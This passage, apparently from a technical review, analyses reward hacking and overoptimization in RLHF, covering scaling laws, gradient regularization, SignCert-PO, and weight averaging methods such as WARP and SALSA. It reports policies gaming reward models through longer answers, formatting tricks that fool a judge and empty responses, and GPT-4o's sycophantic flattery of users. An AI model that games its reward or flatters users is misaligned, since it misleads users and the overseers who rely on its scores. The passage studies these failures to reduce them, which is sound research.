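P_train − T_dep = (P_train − P_new) + (P_new − P_dep) + (P_dep − T_dep).

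- **The generalization gap**, P_train − P_new, arises because the policy has adapted to particular training prompts.
- **The deployment shift**, P_new − P_dep, arises because users ask for things that were rare or absent in training.
- **The proxy gap**, P_dep − T_dep, arises because the reward model overrates the policy's responses.

For example, if the four averages are 2.0, 1.9, 1.6 and 0.9, the total overstatement is 1.1. Of that, 0.1 is the generalization gap, 0.3 is the deployment shift and 0.7 is the proxy gap.

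Research on flatness mostly studies the generalization gap. The tests of averaged image classifiers on sketches and paintings come closer to the deployment shift, because the pictures changed but the correct labels did not. Neither involves a proxy gap, which would remain even if developers could train on every prompt users will ever send.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap for a single response as true reward minus proxy reward, with the opposite sign. They argue that strong optimization pushes a policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. The reward model therefore has its own generalization problem, because it learned from one policy's responses and must score another's.

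Developers can measure the generalization gap and the deployment shift by running the reward model on new prompts. Measuring the proxy gap requires people or an independent evaluator, and also a common scale, because proxy scores have no fixed zero point. Researchers often solve the scale problem by comparing gains over the starting policy.

### Why selecting high scores inflates them

Even if a reward model's errors average zero over the starting policy's responses, its highest scores will be too high on average, because a response can score well either by being good or by benefiting from an error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

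Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the effect with a simple model. The proxy score is X̂ = X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then

E[X | X̂ = x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the two variances are equal, a response's expected true reward is half its score. For example, suppose both variances are 1 and we use best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The winner of 16 responses has an expected score of 2.5 and an expected true reward of 1.25. The winner of 1,000 has an expected score of 4.6 and an expected true reward of 2.3. The overstatement nearly doubles, from 1.25 to 2.3, although the reward model is the same.

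Halving every score would remove the overstatement in this example, but best-of-n would still choose the same response. The right correction is also hard to know in practice, because the noise may be larger for unfamiliar responses.

Normal noise cannot explain overoptimization, because in this model the true reward keeps rising with the score. The true reward declines only if errors are especially bad among the highest scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw that always gives it the top score, while its true reward is −2. If all other responses follow the same normal distributions as before, best-of-n has an expected true reward of 1.06 with 10 samples, 1.41 with 100 and −0.42 with 1,000. The exploit rarely appears among 10 samples, but it appears among 1,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-n always selects it when it appears.

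As n grows, the true reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does so at most once. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the lower half of proxy scores, 0 from there to the top 1%, and 1 again in the top 1%, except for the top 0.01%, where it is 0. The average true reward is then 0.51 with one sample, 0.10 with ten, 0.90 with 1,000 and almost 0 with 100,000. A single peak follows if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases.

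### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the decline using GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

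They expressed the gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β take different values for the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gain of 1 at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak occurs at about 148 samples.

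Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, because its slope there would be infinite.

They attribute part of the gap to ordinary selection on noise, which lowers α. They attribute most of the eventual decline, and therefore β, to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

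At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

Collecting new labels during training should reduce the decline. If developers retrain the reward model in k rounds and α and β stay constant, the formula implies an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this figure but did not test it.

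*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

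Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

A larger KL budget stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to choose better responses. The derivation assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed.

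They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The first two results are too close to tell which logarithmic rule is right, but √log M fit better in tests with larger proxies.

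Either rule implies diminishing returns from extra labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The rule describes the height of the peak, not the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, but they have not yet tested the rule with human labels or a trained policy.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

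Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not reflect what people want, a source of error that experiments with a gold model leave out. OpenAI encountered a likely example in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

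This can happen in a combined objective. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With coefficients of 0.8 for the primary reward and 0.2 for user feedback, the candid answer leads by 0.4. Changing the coefficients to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI does not give its actual coefficients.

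Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The metrics for that trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just started using as a reward in training, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this error. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update on April 28.

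Unfamiliar prompts were probably not the main cause, since the ratings came from ChatGPT's own users. The case fits a proxy gap better, because people sometimes reward answers that do not serve them. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolated the new signal. It also doesn't say how it combines separately tested adjustments into one model, so the case is not evidence for or against weight averaging.

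### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward model

If a reward hack depends on a narrow error in the reward model, training might avoid it by avoiding narrow peaks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a training method. Gradient regularization maximizes

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

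where J(θ) is the expected proxy reward of a policy with weights θ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, but noisy training never stays exactly at the top. If the reward near a peak is −½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the top, the squared gradient is h²x². A penalty on the squared gradient is therefore a hundred times larger at the same distance from a peak with ten times the curvature. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is equivalent to gradient regularization with particular settings.

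Ackermann and colleagues then argue that a flat maximum makes the reward model more accurate on the policy's own responses. They call a maximum flat if changing the weights by up to a distance ℰ lowers the expected proxy reward by no more than a small amount.

They next connect changes in the weights to changes in the responses by treating each response as a point in a continuous space, and the policy as a normal distribution around a mean response. A small change to the weights shifts the mean. If no such change lowers the reward much, the corresponding shifts in the response cannot lower it much either. The proxy reward must therefore be fairly level around the policy's typical responses, so few pairs of similar responses there will have very different scores.

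This step adapts a proof from Lee and Yoon's *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their proof assumes the reward stays constant near the maximum, while Ackermann and colleagues let it fall slightly.

The last step compares proxy and true reward on similar responses. Suppose the true reward cannot change faster than a rate L, so that two responses within a distance δ differ by at most Lδ in true reward. If the proxy scores differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the reward model must be wrong about that pair. Let p be the share of the policy's response pairs with this problem. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

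excess loss ≥ 2p · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))².

The excess loss measures how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would, and σ is the logistic function from the preference model. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and p = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.022, and halving p halves this minimum.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the reward model's error. Sharp differences between similar responses prove that the model is inaccurate. Having fewer of them lowers the bound, but the actual error may stay high for other reasons.

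The proof also relies on assumptions that fit language models poorly. It requires a normally distributed policy, a smooth proxy reward, and a mean response that can move in every direction as the weights change. But text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they concede that the true reward in mathematics may still change abruptly, since only one answer is correct.

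A small gradient can have other causes. In GRPO, the gradient is zero if every response to a prompt gets the same score, and it shrinks as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. A policy that has completely settled on one exploit could therefore look flat. As with other measures of flatness, rescaling the weights can change the gradient's size without changing the policy.

### Reference resets

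Ackermann and colleagues first tested their argument with reference resets, an existing technique that periodically makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. After a reset, the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from that new reference rather than from the initial model.

They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true reward. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply, then declined along with the sharpness of the policy and the proxy's loss on the policy's current responses. This matches the argument's prediction, but it is only a correlation.

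Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.0%.

A weaker KL penalty could also produce such gains. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, the policy after i cycles is

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(i · R(x, y)/τ),

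which is also the optimum of a single run with a penalty of τ/i. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried weaker fixed penalties, and a schedule that lowered the penalty to τ/i in cycle i without changing the reference. No fixed penalty matched the resets. The schedule clearly improved on a fixed penalty but also fell short. A weaker penalty therefore explains part of the gain. Flatness may explain the rest, but the experiment does not isolate it.

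### Gradient regularization in practice

Explicit gradient regularization requires computing a second gradient at slightly changed weights. This adds little time, because generating responses takes far longer than updating the policy. In one mathematics experiment, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update time rose from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels for the reward model and judged how often the final responses beat reference responses.

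| Training on AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, but it beat the KL penalty by less than two points on the smaller models. At 3B, the researchers tried only two strengths for the KL penalty and one for gradient regularization. They also used a higher learning rate for gradient regularization, because they had tuned the rate separately for each method at 1.5B. Across three pairs of starting policies and reward models at 1.5B, gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization.

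A second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one version, a program checked each answer against the correct one. In the other, a small language model was given the correct answer and rated the policy's response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Training on GSM8K | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
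| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 1.5B policy trained with the judge almost completely lost its ability to solve the problems. In the 0.5B runs, the policy learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as this began, which supports the idea that this hack was a sharp peak.

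Most of the gain from gradient regularization with the judge probably comes from a smaller proxy gap. At 1.5B, regularization beat unregularized training by 2.8 points with the program and by 65.9 with the judge. At 0.5B, it won by 4.1 and 20.3 points. Better generalization to new problems could help in both versions, but avoiding the judge's errors can help only with the judge.

Part of the gain with the program may reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and format. The reward included up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for format, so a wrong but perfectly formatted answer could earn more than half the total reward. Gradient regularization improved accuracy but slightly reduced adherence to the format. As with the equal-weight sum in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, higher accuracy does not show that the policy scored higher on the combined objective.

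The KL penalty may also have been a weak baseline on these problems, because Ackermann and colleagues took the strength of each penalty from earlier experiments without tuning it. Each result at 0.5B comes from three runs, and each result at 1.5B comes from one.

Gradient regularization did not always beat a KL penalty. In single-run tests of design choices on the Reddit task with Pythia 1B, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. But another test on the same task directly supports the flatness argument. With strong gradient regularization, the reward model's loss on the responses of Qwen2.5-0.5B fell below its starting level, which means the policy had moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately than the initial ones.

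### Testing the reward model's sensitivity instead

Gradient regularization is based on how the reward changes when the policy's weights change, while another approach is based on how the training signal changes when the reward model's weights change. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a response it should discourage.

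They calculate how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change before the sign flips. For response j this distance is

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where Aⱼ is the advantage, hⱼ is the vector of features that the last layer receives, and h̄ is the average of these vectors over the group of responses. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε sets how much error to allow for.

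For example, suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features are at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the first response less strongly and discourages the second, more unusual one. An unusual response therefore needs a large advantage before training reinforces it.

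On the Reddit task with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary training lowered the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. SignCert-PO did best in five of six settings. In the sixth, it scored 66.0%, behind the 78.3% of a method that changes how the reward model trains.

The 21.0% baseline was probably weak. Ono and colleagues report KL penalties of up to 0.01 for this model. Ackermann and colleagues used the same task, policy model and gold model, tried penalties from 0.03 to 0.08, and reached 62.2% without either new method. The two experiments may differ in other ways, such as the amount of preference data, but a stronger penalty might have given much of the same gain. SignCert-PO also does not replace the penalty, since the gold reward collapsed at a penalty of 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO.

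For image generators, *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to flatten the reward itself. The method scores each image after making the small change that would lower its reward most, so an image gains little from a fragile pattern. Combining this method with changes to the weights reduced reward hacking most.

The methods make different things robust. Lee and Yoon study a policy's resistance to disturbances and report that robustness to changed actions also helps when the environment or the reward function changes. Ackermann and colleagues use the same robustness to argue that the reward model is accurate near the policy. Ono and colleagues reduce the influence of scores that a slightly different reward model might reverse, without considering the policy's flatness. None of these methods detects an error that stays the same under every small change.

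### Reward hacks that are not sharp

Many reward hacks are probably of this kind. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, one commenter doubts that reward hacking is generally more brittle than other behaviour. The commenter argues that the reward function doesn't contain the distinction people draw between a hack and a good solution, so there is little reason for hacks to have a distinctive shape.

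For example, Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers, even past the point where length helps. Its score rises slightly with each added sentence, so similar responses get similar scores. The 2024 work on DPO-like methods found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. Tightly limiting how far the policy moves therefore does not rule out this kind of error.

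A flawed reward model can also be flat where the true reward is not. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward model that gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training may settle on it even without a peak in the reward. Sycophancy in GPT-4o may have been similarly broad, since it appeared in many kinds of conversation, but OpenAI did not measure its sharpness.

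Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy reward has flat but incorrect maxima, gradient regularization could favour them and even cause reward hacking. Monitoring the gradient during training would then be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments, which were limited to models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Their results also do not show that weight averaging would reduce reward hacking. Gradient regularization penalizes sharpness throughout training, while averaging happens after training and does not guarantee a flatter reward. Even if averaging moved a policy off a sharp peak, it could leave a broad preference for length or flattery unchanged.

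## What happens when RLHF policies are averaged?

When several policies are trained on the same reward model, their average gets more proxy reward than a single run at the same distance from the starting model. Part of the effect is less optimization, because a plain average lies closer to the starting model than the policies that went into it. The rest probably comes from cancelling changes specific to individual runs. Averaging an RLHF policy with its starting model also restores some abilities that RLHF weakened. These results don't show that averaging reduces reward hacking, because the most detailed experiments had no independent reward model.

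### The WARP algorithm

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret et al., 2024) averages weights at three points in RLHF training and then repeats the procedure. All its policies train on the same reward, so merging them involves no trade-off between objectives, unlike merging policies trained on different rewards.

The first average replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty. As Nathan Lambert (2025) explains in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is usually a fixed model, most often the instruction-tuned one. WARP uses an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights θ:

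θ_ema ← (1 − μ)θ_ema + μθ, with μ = 0.01.

After every training step, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the current policy. The starting weights make up 37% of the reference after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually go. Reference resets have a similar effect, but they move the reference in jumps.

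The second average merges policies from separate runs. Two policies start from the same weights θ_init and see the same prompts in different orders. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be their updates, meaning the differences between their final weights and θ_init. The merged policy is

θ_merged = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] δ₂,

where Ω is the angle between the updates and λ = 0.5. This is the SLERP formula that T-Tech used, but T-Tech applied it to the full weights, which makes it nearly a plain average. The updates in WARP were roughly at right angles, so each coefficient is 0.71 instead of 0.5. When Ramé and colleagues applied SLERP to the full weights as a check, it performed much like a plain average.

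The third average moves the merged policy back towards the starting model:

θ_η = (1 − η)θ_init + ηθ_merged.

Setting η = 1 leaves the merged policy unchanged, and η = 0 returns it to θ_init. WARP uses the policy at η = 0.3 as θ_init for the next round. If the two updates are equally long and at right angles, the new starting point is θ_init + 0.21(δ₁ + δ₂), where θ_init is the old starting point. Its distance from the old starting point is 0.3 times that of either trained policy.

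Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Google's Gemma 7B, using REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. They set the strength of the KL penalty, β, to 0.1. They ran five rounds with two policies each, training every policy for 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two.

### What WARP gained

Ramé and colleagues compared policies by their proxy reward and by their KL divergence from the supervised starting model. With a fixed reference and a KL penalty of 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. A penalty of 0.01 let it rise to −0.46. Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving reference matched the reward from the 0.01 penalty at low KL and then reached higher rewards.

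They attribute part of this gain to the gradual weakening of the penalty. A useful comparison would keep the reference fixed and weaken the penalty over time. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, this produced some but not all of the gain from resetting the reference.

The SLERP merge had a higher proxy reward than either policy, at a slightly higher KL. Ramé and colleagues varied η to trace a front of policies between the merge and the starting model. This front lay above the training trajectories of both runs, so the merged policies had higher reward at any given KL. Merging up to five policies raised the front further, as did each new round, though later rounds raised it less.

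The researchers also compared the policies' answers directly with those of two other models. An answer scored 0.5 for being slightly better, 1 for better and 1.5 for much better, with negative scores for worse answers.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Released Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Single run with moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
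| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

These comparisons are the best evidence that WARP improved more than just the proxy reward. The first round beat the single run by 0.06 to 0.07 points, using twice as much training. By the end of the third round, WARP had used 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as the single run. Scores stopped improving after the third round, even though the proxy reward at a given KL was still rising. Overoptimization could produce this pattern, but the differences between the last three rounds are small enough to be noise.

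The policy from the third round scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1. It also scored higher on harder math problems (31.0 against 25.6) and slightly higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test (57.6 against 56.4). But Ramé and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the supervised starting model or the single run, so the gain over Gemma 1.1 may come partly from other differences in training, such as the prompts or the reward model.

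The fronts show more proxy reward per unit of KL, but they provide little evidence about reward hacking, because a policy that exploits the reward model more efficiently would produce the same result. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimization because they had a gold reward model to check the proxy against. Ramé and colleagues trained on the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to check it against. They acknowledge that their reward model approximates human preferences well only near the supervised model, and that a policy can hack it further away.

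There is direct evidence that the policies hacked the reward through length. Responses became longer as the KL rose, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's preference for long answers. At the same KL, responses were longer in the third round than in the first, so equal KL did not mean equal hacking. Adding a length penalty to the reward made responses much shorter. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it reduced verbosity and gave a better front.

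Google appears to have used WARP in its released model Gemma 3. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) lists it among the model's post-training techniques, together with WARM, which averages reward models. The paper does not measure what either method contributed.

### Is averaging just less optimization?

Averaging might help only because it undoes some of the training. If two updates have the same length ℓ and the angle between them is Ω, the update of their plain average has length

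ℓ · √((1 + cos Ω)/2).

If two policies' updates from the starting model each have length ℓ and are at right angles, their average has length 0.71ℓ, so it is 29% closer to the starting model than either policy. With five such updates, all at right angles to one another, the average has length 0.45ℓ. The effect is weaker for supervised fine-tuning, where Ramé and colleagues cite typical angles between 40 and 80 degrees. The average of two such updates keeps 77% to 94% of their length.

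Moving an overoptimized policy back toward its starting point can raise the true reward even if no errors cancel. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For small updates, d is roughly proportional to the length of the update. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at d ≈ 20, and a policy at d = 40 has a gain of 3.1. Multiplying the length of its update by 0.71 reduces d to about 28 and raises the gain to 4.7. Stopping the run earlier could have achieved the same gain, and stopping at the peak would have given 5.0.

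An experiment that finds a higher true reward after plain averaging therefore needs a comparison at equal KL. Without that comparison, the result may only show that the individual runs trained for too long.

Averaging can still have an advantage at equal KL. In a simple model of this, two updates are equally long and at right angles, and each raises the reward by 1. The reward changes linearly with the weights, and the KL grows with the square of the update's length.

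| Policy | Length of update | Gain in reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One run, interpolated back | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Plain average of two runs | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SLERP merge of two runs | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

In this example, the plain average keeps the full reward gain of a single update at half the KL, while shortening a single update to the same KL loses 29% of the gain. Averaging does better because both updates contain the changes that raise the reward, so those are preserved, while the other changes differ between the runs and partly cancel. SLERP here is the plain average stretched by a factor of 1.41, which restores the original length and increases the reward gain, with the KL back at that of a single update.

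The direction of WARP's results is consistent with this model. Plain averaging mostly lowered the KL, while SLERP mostly raised the reward. SLERP's gain is hard to attribute to less optimization, because its merged update is as long as the original updates.

To test more directly whether averaging works only by limiting optimization, Ramé and colleagues also interpolated a single run back towards its start. This gained much less than merging two runs first. Averaging four late checkpoints from the single run before interpolating did not help, presumably because the checkpoints were too similar. They also varied how long the policies trained before merging. Longer training followed by a smaller η gave more reward than shorter training, even at low KL. If limiting optimization were the only benefit, shorter training should have done as well.

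Doubling the penalty to 0.2 in a run with a moving reference brought some of the same benefit, slightly improving the trade-off between reward and KL, but it slowed training.

The experiments do not include a comparison at equal compute. A single run with twice the batch size would also average away noise, but at every step instead of once at the end. By Ghari and colleagues' result that merging after every gradient step is the same as direct optimization, two runs merged after each step would amount to one run with a doubled batch. Without a comparison to that larger-batch run, WARP's results do not show that separate training is better than using the same compute on one policy.

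The simple model also applies to errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, both policies learn to write them, so their updates share this tendency. A plain average preserves it, and SLERP strengthens it by the same factor of 1.41 as any useful change. So even if less optimization does not fully explain the higher proxy reward, it remains unclear whether the true reward benefits equally.

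### Averaging with the starting model to keep other abilities

RLHF can weaken abilities that its reward does not measure, an effect known as the alignment tax. Researchers also use interpolation towards the starting model to counter this effect, and they have compared it with more alternatives here than in its first use. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless. In their main experiments, they repeatedly sampled 32 responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

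They then interpolated between the model's weights from before and after RLHF. Every method that protected the model's other abilities also reduced the reward somewhat, so they compared the trade-offs.

| Alternative to averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Stopping RLHF early, penalizing changes to the weights, low-rank adapters, or distillation from the starting model | Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these across their settings |
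| A stronger KL penalty in PPO (0.05, 0.1 or 0.2) | Averaging gave a clearly better trade-off |
| Mixing pre-training data into RLHF | Better than averaging on reading comprehension, worse on common sense and translation |

Early stopping is the most relevant comparison for the question of less optimization, because it and interpolation both return a policy between the start and end of one run. Random drift may explain why interpolation does better. Suppose the useful change grows in proportion to training steps, while the drift grows with the square root of their number. Stopping halfway then keeps 50% of the useful change but 71% of the drift, while interpolating halfway between the initial and final policies keeps 50% of both.

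Lin and colleagues instead attribute their result to feature diversity. In a simplified model of two classifiers, they prove that averaging helps more when the tasks are similar and the classifiers rely on different features, because those features are less likely to fail together. They expect tasks to have most in common in a network's early layers, which represent basic properties of words. When they averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved. This is surprising if interpolation only trades reward for other abilities, because the reward should then have fallen.

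They used this finding to choose a separate mixing coefficient for each third of the network. For Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%, while the reading score rose from 41.2 to 42.5.

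Using six or nine separately weighted parts instead of three increased the reward but lowered reading comprehension, which Lin and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. Choosing coefficients to maximize a reward is itself a form of optimization, so searching over many coefficients can bring back some of the problem that averaging was meant to reduce.

These results are in one respect stronger evidence than WARP's fronts, because the reading and translation tests do not depend on the reward model. They show that averaging recovers abilities that RLHF had damaged. However, the tests do not measure reward hacking either, because losing these abilities and hacking the reward can each happen without the other.

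### A model soup as the KL reference

Averaging can also take place before reinforcement learning begins. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds. The policy started from the first copy, but the KL penalty measured its distance from the average of both:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_soup), with θ_soup = ½(θ₁ + θ₂).

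SALSA uses the average of two copies of a model as its reference because the average already earned more proxy reward than either copy before any reinforcement learning. The paper compares SALSA with ordinary PPO on three models and three sets of prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

Most comparisons were ties. With Llama2-7B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, SALSA won 102 times, lost 62 and tied 335. The gap between wins and losses is unlikely to be due to chance. On the UltraFeedback prompts, SALSA won 477 times and lost 447 with the same model, which chance could easily explain.

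The PPO baseline had also improved little in training. On Arena-Hard, Llama2-7B trained with PPO beat its supervised starting model 58 times and lost 52 times. Chegini and colleagues chose the penalty with the best win rate for each method, which was 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA, twenty times weaker. When they trained PPO with the weaker penalty, it produced gibberish. The averaged reference seems to have allowed more optimization before the policy broke down, so less optimization cannot explain SALSA's gain.

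It is less clear that averaging the weights was essential. Chegini and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy's mean KL divergence from the two copies, and this did not beat PPO. Yet the two penalties should be similar, because

½KL(π ‖ π₁) + ½KL(π ‖ π₂) = KL(π ‖ π_mix) + constant,

where π_mix is proportional to √(π₁π₂) and the constant depends only on the prompt. The alternative therefore uses the average of the two copies' log-probabilities as its reference, and the weight average approximates the same thing when the copies are close. Either the copies were too far apart for the approximation, or tuning and noise account for part of the difference. The ablations also leave out a PPO run that both starts from the soup and uses it as the reference, which would show whether the policy simply benefits from a better model.

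Using a soup as the reference introduced a new reward hack. Under strong KL penalties, SALSA's responses shrank towards zero length, because an empty response has no KL divergence from any reference. Ordinary PPO starts with a policy identical to its reference, so the penalty is zero at first. With a soup as the reference, the penalty is positive from the first step, and the policy can easily reduce it by writing less.

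## What happens when reward models are averaged?

Averaging reward models is meant to remove some of their errors before the policy can exploit them, whereas averaging policies leaves those errors in place. The averaged reward is harder to exploit than a single model's, but averaging often delays overoptimization rather than preventing it. Later tests have had mixed results on whether averaging the models' weights works better than averaging their scores. Developers can use differences between the models' scores to penalize responses whose reward is uncertain, but averaging the weights leaves only one score.

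### The WARM procedure

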